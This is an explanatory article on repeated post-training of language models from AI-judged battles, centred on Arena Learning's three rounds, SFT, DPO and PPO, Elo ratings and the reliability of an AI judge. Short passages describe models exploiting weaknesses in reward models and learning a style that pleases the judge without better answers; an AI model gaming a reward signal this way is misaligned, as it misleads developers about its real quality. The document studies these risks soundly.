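# Repeated post-training of language models on AI-judged battles: gains per round and risks of drift

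## How a loop of AI-judged training works

Pretraining, the first and largest phase of training, teaches a language model to continue text. Given a question, the model may answer it, or it may continue with the kind of text that tends to surround such questions on the web. Developers then use post-training to make the model give useful answers. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides post-training into imitation of good answers, training on preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check.

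The preferences used in training first came from paid human raters. Another language model is a much cheaper source and makes the procedure easy to repeat. In each round, the model under training (the target model) competes against other models in answering prompts, an AI judge picks the winners, and the developers train the target model on the verdicts. The updated model then enters the next round of battles. Within a round, the developers may apply up to three training methods, or stages: supervised fine-tuning (SFT), direct preference optimization (DPO) and proximal policy optimization (PPO).

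### One prompt through one round

In a simulated battle, the target model and an opponent model, which may be much stronger, answer the same prompt, such as a request to explain why the sky is blue in words a ten-year-old can follow. A program puts the prompt and both answers into a template and sends it to the judge model, which returns a score from 1 to 10 for each answer, with an explanation. *Arena Learning* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that Microsoft and Tsinghua University built on battles in this format.

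Judges can favor an answer because of its place in the template, so the program swaps the two answers and has the judge score them again. Suppose the target model's answer gets 6 and the opponent's 8 in the first order, and 7 and 8 in the second. The opponent wins both times, by 1.5 points on average. If the two orders had produced different winners, the developers would have needed a rule for whether to average the scores, call it a tie, or drop the prompt. Luo and colleagues also set a minimum margin, which kept near-ties out of the training data.

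All three stages can use this one verdict. In SFT, the target model learns to imitate the opponent's answer because the opponent won. Prompts that the target model won add no examples to the SFT data. In DPO, the two answers form a preference pair, with the opponent's marked as chosen and the target model's as rejected. In PPO, pairs like this one train a separate reward model to give any answer a numerical score, and the reward model then scores new answers from the target model. Luo and colleagues ran the stages in that order, with new battles on a new batch of prompts before each.

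Then the updated model battles again. If training worked, it loses on fewer prompts, so each round yields fewer examples for SFT. The prompts it still loses on tend to be harder.

### Imitating the winner: SFT

A language model writes one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one), and at every step it assigns a probability to each possible next token. SFT minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

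where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer to imitate, $|y|$ its length in tokens, and $\pi_\theta$ the model with its adjustable parameters $\theta$. In words: go through the answer token by token, look up the probability that the model gave to the token that really comes next, and adjust the parameters so that these probabilities rise. A token to which the model gave a probability of one half costs 0.69. One to which it gave 1% costs 4.6.

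Every token carries the same weight, as Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) point out in their survey, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*. So the model copies the opponent's stock opening phrase and any factual error the judge missed as strongly as the opponent's good explanation of scattered light. The model's own losing answer is not used.

### Turning verdicts into scores

DPO and PPO use the losing answer too. Both usually rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It supposes that each answer has a hidden score $r$, and that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the difference between their scores:

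$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $y_w$ is the winning answer and $y_l$ the losing one. Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of winning, while a lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance and a lead of 3 gives it 95%. Because the model gives each answer a single score, if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A must usually beat C. Real judges may not be that consistent. The model also implies that the chance of an upset approaches zero as the gap in scores grows. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) thought this unrealistic for people and assumed that a rater answers at random 10% of the time, however wide the gap.

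A reward model is a network that outputs $r$. Developers often start from a copy of the language model, change its last layer so that it produces a single number, and fit it to preference pairs by minimizing

$$\mathcal{L}_{R}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\right]$$

The loss is small when the reward model scores the chosen answer well above the rejected one, and large when it ranks them the other way round. Reward models fit human choices only loosely, partly because raters disagree. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) found that their raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Their reward models predicted the choices of raters absent from the training data about 70% of the time.

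### Training on the scores: PPO

PPO uses the reward model as a stand-in for the judge. The target model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Unchecked, this would push the target model toward whatever text the reward model overrates. The objective therefore includes a cost for moving away from a fixed reference model, usually the target model as it stood after SFT:

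$$\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

The second term, the KL penalty, measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the reference model, scaled by a coefficient $\beta$. For a single answer, the penalty is $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. With $\beta$ at 0.1, an answer that training has made ten times as likely as it was under the reference model loses 0.23 points of reward. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) justify the penalty on the grounds that the reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, and that a model without the penalty can collapse onto a few high-reward answers.

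PPO has a second brake, which limits the size of each update. It maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\big)\right], \qquad \rho_t=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

The advantage $A_t$ estimates how much better a token turned out than the average choice at that point, after accounting for the KL penalty. The ratio $\rho_t$ is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer. Once the ratio leaves the range from $1-\varepsilon$ to $1+\varepsilon$ in the direction the advantage favors, the token stops contributing to the update.

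Clipping and the KL penalty both restrain how much training changes the model. Wang and colleagues explain that clipping compares the model with a recent version of itself, which keeps changing during training, while the KL penalty compares it with a frozen reference model. If the developers use each round's finished model as the reference for the next round, the KL penalty restrains the change within each round but sets no fixed limit on the total change across rounds.

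### Skipping the reward model: DPO

Rafailov and colleagues found a way to do without both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. They start from the KL-penalized objective, which has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}r(x,y)\Big)$$

The best model takes the reference model's probabilities and tilts them toward high reward. $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one, and in practice it is out of reach, because it is a sum over every possible answer. But the equation also works backwards, giving the reward in terms of the model: $r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$. Bradley-Terry needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. $Z(x)$ is the same for both answers, so it cancels, and what remains is a loss on the language model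 itself:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h_\theta(y_w)-h_\theta(y_l)\,]\big)\Big], \qquad h_\theta(y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

Training compares how much the probability of each answer has changed from the reference model, and widens the gap in favour of the chosen answer over the rejected one. At the start, the model and the reference are identical and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the chosen answer and halves that of the rejected one, then with $\beta$ at 0.3 the loss falls to 0.51. Pairs that the model still ranks the wrong way round get the largest updates. The loss depends only on this gap, so it can fall while the chosen answer becomes *less* likely, as long as the probability of the rejected one falls faster.

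### Whose text the model trains on

On-policy data are training answers written by the current version of the model being trained. PPO uses on-policy data, since the target model writes every answer that PPO scores just before the update. SFT on lost battles does not, because it trains the target model on an opponent's answers, which makes it a form of distillation (training one model on another's answers). DPO can use either kind of data. If a developer samples both answers in a pair from the target model, the pair is on-policy when written but becomes less so as training changes the model. If the pair comes from a battle between models, at least one answer was written by a model other than the target.

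The usual argument for on-policy data is that a model trained only on a teacher's text has never seen what follows its own mistakes, so one odd token can lead to another. In *Lecture 7* of a course on post-training, Lambert cites a result from imitation learning. If the learner errs at a rate of $\varepsilon$ per step on the teacher's text, its total loss over $L$ steps can grow as $\varepsilon L^2$. If the teacher instead corrects the learner's own attempts, the loss grows as $\varepsilon L$. Over 500 steps, the bounds differ by a factor of about 500. These are worst-case bounds, and Lambert treats their application to language models as an analogy, so they are not a reason to expect a difference that large in practice.

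A drawback of on-policy data is that they contain only what the model already writes. If the model never produces a correct proof of some theorem, ranking its attempts won't supply one, but a stronger opponent may write one on the first try.

### Reading an Elo rating

Developers can use the battles to measure progress as well as to train. The common yardstick is the Elo rating, which comes from chess. Only differences between ratings carry meaning, and a difference converts into an expected win rate:

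$$P(\text{win})=\frac{1}{1+10^{-\text{gap}/400}}$$

where the gap is the model's rating minus its opponent's. A gap of 343 points implies that the higher-rated model wins about 88% of battles. A gap of 32 points implies about 55%, and 28 points about 54%. (These are the gains over three successive rounds that Luo and colleagues reported for the smaller of their two models.) Gaps add up, so the three together make 403 points, or a win rate of about 91% for the final model against the first. Win rates do not add up in this way, and a gain of 30 points is easy to overrate: it amounts to four or five extra wins in a hundred over an even match.

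The Elo formula is the Bradley-Terry formula in different units, a connection that Christiano and colleagues noted for rewards. One point of Bradley-Terry score equals about 174 Elo points. Chatbot Arena, a public website where people vote on answers from anonymous models, first reported Elo scores and then switched to Bradley-Terry coefficients. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) considered the coefficients better for statistical estimation. Both kinds of rating predict wins as decided by the judge that produced them, so an Elo rating from an AI judge predicts what that AI judge will prefer.

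### Where the new information comes from

Loops that look alike on a diagram can differ in what enters from outside, and this decides how to read their gains.

In a loop with an outside judge and stronger opponents, such as Arena Learning, the model learns from both the judge's verdicts and the opponents' text. A gain may come from the judging or from copying better models. To tell which, a developer would have to compare the loop with plain imitation of the same opponents on the same prompts.

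A loop can also keep the outside judge and drop the opponent models. The target model writes two or more answers to each prompt, the judge ranks them, and the model trains on the ranking. It sees no text from other models, so the rankings are the only source of improvement. Training shifts probability among answers the model could already produce, toward those the judge prefers, whether the judge's reasons are good or bad.

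In a self-judging loop, one model both writes the answers and ranks them. The only outside inputs are the prompts and the grading instructions. Such a loop can work if the model recognizes good answers more reliably than it writes them. However, the loop cannot correct errors that affect both writing and judging. If the model has learned a false claim, it will write the claim and then accept it as correct when judging. If the developers use the newest version as the judge, the standard changes every round, so scores from different rounds are not comparable.

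### From human raters to simulated arenas

This kind of loop predates chatbots. Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and asked which was better. They trained a reward model on these comparisons, used it to train the system, and sent clips of the system's new behavior back to the raters, with all three steps running at the same time. About an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. The researchers found that collecting comparisons during training kept the system from exploiting weaknesses in the reward model.

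Ouyang and colleagues applied the method to GPT-3 with the help of about 40 contractors. Raters preferred the answers of their 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. They note that the comparison and PPO steps can be repeated indefinitely on the current best model, although most of their own comparisons came from models that had gone through SFT but not PPO. According to Wang and colleagues, Anthropic repeated these steps in 2022, retraining on new human feedback roughly every week.

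Later that year Anthropic replaced part of the human feedback. In its method, Constitutional AI, a model criticized and revised its own answers using written principles, and in a second step a model used such principles to choose between pairs of answers. Developers then ran the usual preference training on those choices. Lambert puts the cost of a human preference label at $1 to $10 or more and that of an AI label at under one cent. But by Lambert's account, models weren't reliable enough to supervise training data until GPT-4, in 2023. Lambert also passes on a rule of thumb that AI labels are less noisy than human labels but more biased. This is worrying in a loop because noise tends to average out over many comparisons, while a bias can skew training in the same direction every round.

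Chatbot Arena opened to the public in the spring of 2023. A visitor types any prompt, two anonymous models answer, and the visitor votes before learning their names. Chiang and colleagues counted about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users by January 2024, and *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports over 3 million by April 2025, when the site was called LMArena. Its founders asked for comparisons because so many different people could hardly share one grading scale. Later evidence supports that choice. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) examined 1.26 million votes on pairs of models that had not changed between May 2023 and August 2024. The share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, and it also rose among returning voters. Yet in 2024, when most of the votes came in, the stronger model's share of the decisive votes stayed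 flat, so people's rankings held even as their standards changed.

The Arena was hard to use for training because human votes come in slowly and most developers could see only a small part of the data. In July 2024, Luo and colleagues replaced the voters with an AI judge and turned the battles into training data.

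## Arena Learning: what three rounds of simulated battles gained

Luo and colleagues ran the loop for three rounds on two models, which they named WizardLM-β. The smaller began as Mistral AI's Mistral-7B, a pretrained model with 7 billion parameters, and the larger as the same company's Mixtral-8x22B. Both scored higher after every round. But most of the gain came in the first round, and the models learned mainly by copying stronger models' answers, so it takes some work to isolate what the battles contributed.

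### Prompts, opponents and judge

The developers collected prompts from public datasets, including Alpaca, OpenOrca and LMSYS-Chat-1M, a set of real conversations with chatbots. They removed toxic, very short, duplicate and non-English prompts, along with those closest in meaning to the questions in their test sets. That left 276,000 prompts, which they split at random into nine parts of about 30,000. Each round used up three parts, one per stage.

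The 7B model's opponents were Cohere's Command R+, Alibaba's Qwen1.5-72B-Chat, and the much weaker OpenChat-3.5. The larger model faced OpenAI's GPT-4o and an earlier GPT-4, plus Microsoft's own WizardLM-2-8x22B. Luo and colleagues credit Arena Learning with a pivotal role in the success of WizardLM-2, so the larger model learned partly from a model that had itself been trained with Arena Learning. The opponents also battled one another, so both answers in a DPO pair could come from them.

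Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct served as the judge. *WizardArena* (Luo, Sun and colleagues), the version of the work that appeared at the NeurIPS 2024 conference, includes the judge's instructions, which ask for scores based on "helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, level of details". The last criterion could lead the judge to favor long answers.

The developers chose the minimum winning margin for SFT by testing eleven values from 0 to 5 points in the first round. A margin of 0 kept all 30,000 examples and produced a model with an Elo of 1047. A margin of 3 kept only 14,600 examples but raised the Elo to 1117. A margin of 5 kept 9,600 examples, and the Elo fell to 1054, probably because such a high margin discards useful examples. For DPO, the best margin was 2, which gave an Elo of 1187. The choice mattered less for DPO, since margins of 0 and 5 still gave 1165 and 1167.

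### What each model trained on

The starting model was Mistral-7B after SFT on 10,000 conversations from ShareGPT, a collection of chats that ChatGPT users posted. The training data then grew as follows.

| Stage | Training starts from | Model that fights the new battles | Prompts in round 1 | Added in round 2 | Added in round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Pretrained Mistral-7B | Finished model of the round before | Starting set and part 1 | Part 4 | Part 7 |
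| DPO | This round's SFT model | This round's SFT model | Part 2 | Part 5 | Part 8 |
| PPO | This round's DPO model | This round's DPO model | Part 3 | Part 6 | Part 9 |

Every round's SFT started from the pretrained model (second column), so the developers never trained one round's finished model any further. They ran that model in the next battles and used its losses to choose which examples to add to the training data. They then trained a fresh copy of Mistral-7B on all the data accumulated so far.

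This affects how errors carry over between rounds. Any odd behavior the round-one model picked up during PPO disappeared with its weights, unless it changed which battles the model lost. But a wrong verdict from the judge in round one stayed in the data and helped train the models of all three rounds. Old DPO pairs stayed in the data too, so the round-three model still trained on pairs whose losing answers the round-one model had written. Restarting also lowered performance temporarily. The SFT model of round two had a rating of 1163, 51 points below the finished model of round one, and only the later stages raised it.

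### Scores by round

The developers measured progress on WizardArena, their own simulated version of Chatbot Arena, with 2,000 test prompts. They chose 1,000 by sorting their source data into 500 clusters and taking two prompts from each. For the other 1,000, they had GPT-4 rate 10,000 prompts for difficulty and kept the hardest. Thirty-two models, including the WizardLM-β from every round, answered the prompts, and Llama-3-70B again judged the battles between them. The developers fixed the rating of Llama-2-70B-Chat at 1100 to anchor the scale. They estimate that a million battles take nine days on 16 GPUs, while Chatbot Arena would need about a year to collect as many human votes.

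| Model | WizardArena Elo | Gain | Wins against GPT-4o | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 | OpenLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, start | 871 | | 6% | 6.41 | 5.2 | 8.2% | 57.8 |
| 7B, round 1 | 1214 | +343 | 16% | 7.74 | 19.8 | 25.1% | 65.2 |
| 7B, round 2 | 1246 | +32 | 18% | 7.98 | 26.3 | 29.9% | 66.8 |
| 7B, round 3 | 1274 | +28 | 20% | 8.16 | 31.5 | 34.2% | 68.1 |
| 8x22B, start | 889 | | 8% | 6.78 | – | – | – |
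| 8x22B, round 1 | 1318 | +429 | 22% | 7.98 | – | – | – |
| 8x22B, round 2 | 1332 | +14 | 27% | 8.49 | – | – | – |
| 8x22B, round 3 | 1349 | +17 | 34% | 8.85 | 64.3 | 48.9% | 73.7 |

On MT-Bench, GPT-4 grades answers from 1 to 10. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0 measure how often a GPT-4 judge prefers the model's answers to those of a fixed GPT-4 model. The AlpacaEval figure is a length-controlled win rate, which is statistically corrected for the judge's bias toward long answers. The OpenLLM column gives average accuracy on four tests (ARC, HellaSwag, MMLU and TruthfulQA) that have fixed answers and so need no AI judge.

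For the 7B model, the first round produced 85% of the total gain in WizardArena Elo, 72% of the gain on OpenLLM and 56% of the gain on Arena-Hard. The later rounds' share therefore ranged from 15% to 44%, depending on the test. The OpenLLM scores are the best sign that the model improved at more than pleasing judges. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across school and university subjects, rose from 54.4 to 61.5 after the first round, 64.0 after the second and 65.7 after the third. In the conference version, Luo and colleagues also report that the first round raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, from 25% to 46%.

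The larger model's results are less reassuring. The final WizardLM-β beat Mistral AI's own chat version of Mixtral-8x22B on two AI-judged benchmarks, scoring 64.3 against 36.4 on Arena-Hard and 48.9% against 30.9% on AlpacaEval. But it did worse on all four fixed-answer tests, by 1.7 to 4.8 points. The 7B model shows a milder form of this split, matching Llama-3-70B on AlpacaEval but trailing it by 14 points on MMLU. A model can write better answers without knowing more, so these results don't prove that the gains aren't real. They suggest that the larger model learned a way of answering from three rounds of battles, and little that a multiple-choice exam can detect.

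For the 8x22B model, the Elo column also fits badly with the battle results. A gain of 14 points in round two implies that the model should beat its round-one predecessor about 52% of the time, but in Luo and colleagues' pairwise win rates, it won 66% of the battles that did not end in a tie. The round-three model beat the round-two model 58% of the time and the round-one model 75% of the time. Averaged over all 31 opponents, the 8x22B model's win rate rose from 54% after round one to 65% after round two and 72% after round three. One rating per model can't reproduce every pairing, but these gaps are large, and the later rounds achieved far more than gains of 14 and 17 points suggest. For the 7B model, the two measures agree. The round-two and round-three models won 56% and 54% of the battles against their immediate predecessors, close to what their gains of 32 and 28 points imply.

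In the conference version, the 7B model's rating rises from 875 to 1205, 1246 and 1274 over the three rounds. The last two ratings match those in the other version to the nearest point, even though the final model was trained on 56,500 SFT examples instead of 43,700 and scored 7.81 on MT-Bench instead of 8.16. Differences of a few points are too small to rely on.

### Why the later rounds gained less

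The three rounds yielded 14,600, 11,300 and 7,800 new SFT examples as the 7B model lost fewer battles. These counts understate the decline because the developers lowered the minimum losing margin from 3 points to 1 after the first round. With a 1-point minimum throughout, the first round would have yielded 23,600 examples, and the share of prompts yielding an example would have fallen from 79% to 38% to 26%.

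Each round of training used all the data collected so far, so the share of new examples in the SFT data also fell, from 59% in round one to 31% in round two and 18% in round three. More than four-fifths of the round-three data had already been used to train the round-two SFT model, so a large difference between the two models would be surprising.

The SFT examples also got harder, averaging 5.8, 6.5 and 7.4 on a ten-point difficulty scale in successive rounds, compared with 4.7 for prompts in the original data. Writing and extraction prompts dropped out fastest, while coding, math and reasoning prompts made up a growing share. The 7B model overtook Qwen1.5-72B in roleplay and extraction but improved slowly in coding, math and reasoning. A model of its size may not be able to learn advanced math by imitating a few thousand worked answers.

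Finally, the opponents did not change. Command R+ was rated 1337 and Qwen1.5-72B 1321, and the 7B model learned from the same three opponents in every round. As a student approaches the level of a fixed set of teachers, it can gain less from copying them. Neither WizardLM-β model overtook its strongest opponent, and the larger one finished below all three of its opponents.

Luo and colleagues did not test these explanations against one another. They could have done so simply by bringing in stronger opponents for round two and checking whether the gain recovered. The drop in gains came between the first and second rounds. From the second to the third, the 7B model's gain fell only slightly, from 32 to 28 points, and the larger model's rose from 14 to 17.

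The loop ended after the third round. Under the developers' stopping rule, given in the conference version, it ends when a round no longer improves performance significantly. The third round still brought a significant improvement, but it used the last of the nine parts. Three rounds are too few to show whether a fourth or a tenth would have added another 20-odd points, made no difference, or made the model worse.

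### Most of the teaching was distillation

In SFT, every new example was an opponent's answer. For the 7B model, Command R+ wrote 16,800 of the 33,700, Qwen1.5-72B wrote 12,700 and OpenChat-3.5 wrote 4,200. In DPO, the target model's own answers could also win, but they made up only 1,100 of the 19,300 winning answers in the first round, 1,600 of 17,900 in the second and 2,300 of 16,800 in the third. Over the three rounds, opponents wrote 91% of the answers that DPO taught the model to prefer.

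The DPO data moved further from on-policy data as the rounds went on, according to the counts of winning and losing answers in Luo and colleagues' conference version. In round one, the target model had written 1,600 winners and 8,500 losers, so it appeared in 10,100 of the 20,400 pairs. By round three it appeared in only 6,700 of 17,600. In the other 62%, one opponent had beaten another. The loser was most often OpenChat-3.5, which by then wrote nearly two-thirds of all losing answers. As the model improved, DPO trained it more on the difference between a strong opponent and OpenChat, and less on its own mistakes.

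Better opponents produced a better model, as would be expected if most of the gain came from copying them. The developers repeated the 7B model's first round with the opponents used for the larger model (GPT-4o, the earlier GPT-4 and WizardLM-2-8x22B). Its WizardArena rating after that round was 1266, compared with 1214 with the original opponents. With the original opponents, the model reached 1274 after three rounds, and the error intervals of 1266 and 1274 overlap. On WizardArena, better opponents therefore helped about as much as two extra rounds. On MT-Bench, the model scored lower after the single round with better opponents (7.89) than after three rounds with the original ones (8.16).

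Adding opponents also helped, with diminishing returns. In a separate test on the first SFT stage, the first opponent raised the model's rating by 181 points, the second by 35 and the third by 31. Going from three opponents to six added another 36 in total. The number of pairings grows with the square of the number of models, so the developers settled on three.

How the opponents take part matters too. The developers ran the first SFT stage with several line-ups:

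| Opponents in the first SFT stage | Elo of the trained model |
|---|---|
| OpenChat-3.5 only | 924 |
| Qwen1.5-72B only | 1015 |
| Command R+ only | 1028 |
| All three, each on a third of the prompts | 1046 |
| Qwen1.5-72B and Command R+, both on every prompt | 1095 |
| All three on every prompt | 1117 |

Splitting the prompts among three opponents did little better than using Command R+ alone. Letting all three answer every prompt, and having the judge pick the best answer each time, added 71 points. This is the clearest evidence that the judge did more than identify the strongest teacher, since no single model is best at everything. Part of the gain may come from having more training examples, because the target model loses to at least one opponent more often when it faces three per prompt.

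### How much the battles added

The starting model had been trained on only 10,000 conversations, so almost any further training would have helped it. Luo and colleagues compared several ways of choosing data for the first SFT stage. The model's score rose from 871 to 1072 with 10,000 random examples, to 1079 with all 30,000 examples in that part of the data, and to 1108 with 10,000 examples chosen through battles. The SFT model they used, trained on 14,600 examples chosen through battles, reached 1117.

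Of the 246 points gained in the SFT stage, 208 could have been gained without any battles. The whole first round gained 343 points, so at most 135 came from the judge's verdicts, with 38 from SFT and 97 from the DPO and PPO stages that followed. Attributing all 343 points to the battles would therefore overstate their effect, because much of the gain came from ordinary fine-tuning.

Even the 38 points combine the effects of different prompts and different answers, because the battle examples used opponents' answers while the unselected ones seem to have kept the answers already in the datasets. The conference version has a cleaner comparison, in which Command R+ wrote the answers for three competing sets of 10,000 prompts. Training the target model on prompts on which it had lost to Command R+ brought it to 1049. Prompts chosen by INSTAG, a method that looks for complex instructions, brought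 it to 1038, and prompts chosen by IFD, another selection method, brought it to 1035. The 11-point lead over INSTAG amounts to winning 51.6% of battles, so selecting prompts by lost battles worked, but only slightly better than an existing method that needs no battles or judge.

Some of these results are hard to reconcile. The model that learned from battles with Command R+ alone was rated 1028, well below the 1072 from training on 10,000 random examples. When the margin was 0, so that the model imitated the battle winners on all 30,000 prompts, it reached 1047, below the 1079 from unselected data. The settings may have differed between tests, or the original answers may have been better training data than Command R+'s, since some of the source datasets already contained text from GPT models.

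Luo and colleagues did not compare Arena Learning with plain imitation of the same opponents on the prompts of all three rounds, so their tests don't settle how much the battles add. The tests do support a narrower claim that, once a developer has decided to copy stronger models, having a judge pick the best of several answers and drop the near-ties gives a better model from fewer examples. It is less clear whether the process needs repeated rounds, because the later rounds brought new prompts as well as a stronger target model, and no test used the new prompts without the new battles.

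### One judge for training and testing

Llama-3-70B chose the training data and then graded the result. If it favors some style, training would teach the model that style, and the model's WizardArena score would rise even if its answers were no better. The developers acknowledge that a judge model that fails to imitate human raters would compromise both the training data and the rankings.

The developers also used the test set to make decisions. They picked opponents from the top of the WizardArena ranking, set the margins by WizardArena Elo, and sent the best-scoring model of each round into the next one. Each of these choices favors whatever does well with this judge on these prompts. The ratings have an error of about 6 points either way, so picking the best of several similar models can add a few points by luck, which matters for a gain of 14 points but hardly for one of 343. The published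 intervals come from resampling the battles, so they don't include how much the rating would change if the developers trained the same model again.

To check Llama-3's judgments, the developers had GPT-4 judge the WizardArena battles of 17 models, none of them a WizardLM-β. The two judges ranked the models almost identically, but some of their ratings differed considerably. WizardLM-70B, an earlier model from the same group, got 1169 from Llama-3 and 1107 from GPT-4, while Llama-2-13B got 1042 and 974. These differences of 62 and 68 points are each larger than the 7B model's combined gain from its second and third rounds.

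In the only human check, professional annotators compared the final 7B model of the conference version with its three opponents on 200 WizardArena prompts. Excluding ties, they preferred its answers to those of Command R+ 31.8% of the time, Qwen1.5-72B 37.7% and OpenChat-3.5 82.1%. The AI judge, Llama-3-70B, had preferred its answers 34.1%, 41.3% and 79.7% of the time on the same prompts. Samples of this size have an error of 6 to 8 percentage points, so the annotators and the judge agree as closely as could be expected. The final model's standing against those three opponents is therefore probably real.

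The annotators did not rate the starting model or the models from rounds one and two, so there is no human evidence on the gain per round. Even if they had, a sample of 200 prompts would have been too small to detect the gains in the later rounds, because the 7B model's win rate against GPT-4o rose by 2 points in each.

### WizardArena points and human points

The developers present WizardArena as a close stand-in for Chatbot Arena, citing an average consistency of 98.79%. That figure averages three measures: how closely the two rankings agree, how often WizardArena puts two models in the same order as human votes when those votes clearly separate them, and how many pairs of models it can distinguish with confidence.

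Luo and colleagues report different margins for WizardArena over rival benchmarks in different places. In their introduction, they put it 8.58 points ahead of Arena-Hard and 35.23 ahead of MT-Bench. In their table of results, the leads are 10.91 and 55.84 points. On Microsoft's web page about the work, they give 8.58, as in the introduction, and 55.84, as in the table. In the conference version, which compares fewer models and leaves out the strongest, WizardArena has 92.80% and Arena-Hard 91.57%, a lead of just over one point. WizardArena seems to rank models about as well as Arena-Hard or better, but the claim of a large lead is not consistent across versions.

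A ranking can be right while the distances in it are wrong, and for judging gains per round the distances are what count. The weakest and strongest models with ratings on both scales are Mistral-7B-Instruct and GPT-4o. They lie 257 points apart on Chatbot Arena and 501 points apart on WizardArena, and the stretching is very uneven:

| From | To | Gap on Chatbot Arena | Gap on WizardArena |
|---|---|---|---|
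| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Llama-2-70B | 88 | 206 |
| Llama-2-70B | Qwen1.5-32B | 12 | 183 |
| Qwen1.5-32B | Command R+ | 54 | 54 |
| Command R+ | GPT-4o | 103 | 58 |

In its second and third rounds, the 7B model scored in the range of the table's second row, where WizardArena most widens the rating gaps between models relative to Chatbot Arena. Its nearest neighbors there, WizardLM-70B and Starling-7B, are 103 points apart on WizardArena and 10 apart on Chatbot Arena. At that rate, the 7B model's 60-point gain over the last two rounds would equal about 6 points on Chatbot Arena's human-judged scale, or one extra win in a hundred. The larger model rose from 1318 to 1349, in a range where WizardArena narrows the gaps. By the same rough conversion, its 31-point gain would equal around 50 points. The larger model therefore probably improved more in its later rounds than the 7B model did, although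 its Elo rose less. The direct battles and the win rates against GPT-4o support this.

The human annotators' votes stretch the scale even more than the AI judge's verdicts do. Converted into Elo, their preferences put the final 7B model about 133 points below Command R+ and 265 above OpenChat-3.5. The two opponents are therefore nearly 400 points apart, compared with 292 on WizardArena and 98 on Chatbot Arena. The prompts and the raters are likelier causes of the stretching than the AI judge. The developers chose half of the prompts for their difficulty, and the raters were professionals working on a fixed task, while visitors to Chatbot Arena ask whatever they like and vote as they please.

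## What supervised fine-tuning, DPO and PPO each add

In the first round of Arena Learning, SFT raised the 7B model's WizardArena rating far more than DPO did, and DPO raised it more than PPO did. The table gives the gains Luo and colleagues measured with the 7B model's usual opponents and with the stronger opponents they otherwise used for the larger model.

| Stage | Elo gain, usual opponents | Elo gain, stronger opponents | MT-Bench gain, usual opponents | MT-Bench gain, stronger opponents |
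|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | +246 | +293 | +0.94 | +1.19 |
| DPO | +70 | +68 | +0.24 | +0.18 |
| PPO | +27 | +34 | +0.15 | +0.11 |

Of the 52 extra Elo points that the stronger opponents brought, 47 came in the SFT stage, where the model copies their answers outright.

The table can't be used to rank the three methods, because SFT went first, when the model was weakest, and each later stage started from a better model. The stages also used different prompts and very different settings. The learning rate, which scales each adjustment to the model's parameters, was ten times lower for DPO than for SFT, and fifty times lower for PPO. SFT made three passes over its data, DPO two and PPO one. Learning rates for different losses aren't strictly comparable, but PPO's small effect on the rating probably came partly from how little it changed the model.

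The SFT figure captures only part of the effect of SFT, because the starting model had already been through some. The table leaves out the earlier step from a pretrained model to a usable assistant.

The second round allows a fairer but rougher comparison of SFT and DPO. Its SFT model was rated 46 points higher than the first round's (1163 against 1117), and the main difference between them was 11,300 more training examples, drawn from one new part of the prompts. In round one, DPO also used one new part of the prompts and added 70 points. So DPO may have gained more from a fresh batch of prompts than further SFT would have. But the batches came from battles with different versions of the target model, so the 24-point difference is weak evidence.

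DPO and PPO together added 83 points in round two, compared with 97 in round one. However, 51 of those 83 points only recovered what was lost by restarting from the pretrained model.

### How each method uses a lost battle

When the model loses the battle over why the sky is blue, SFT trains it to copy the opponent's whole answer. Once that answer is in the training data, the margin of defeat makes no difference, so a loss by 1.5 points counts as much as a loss by 5.

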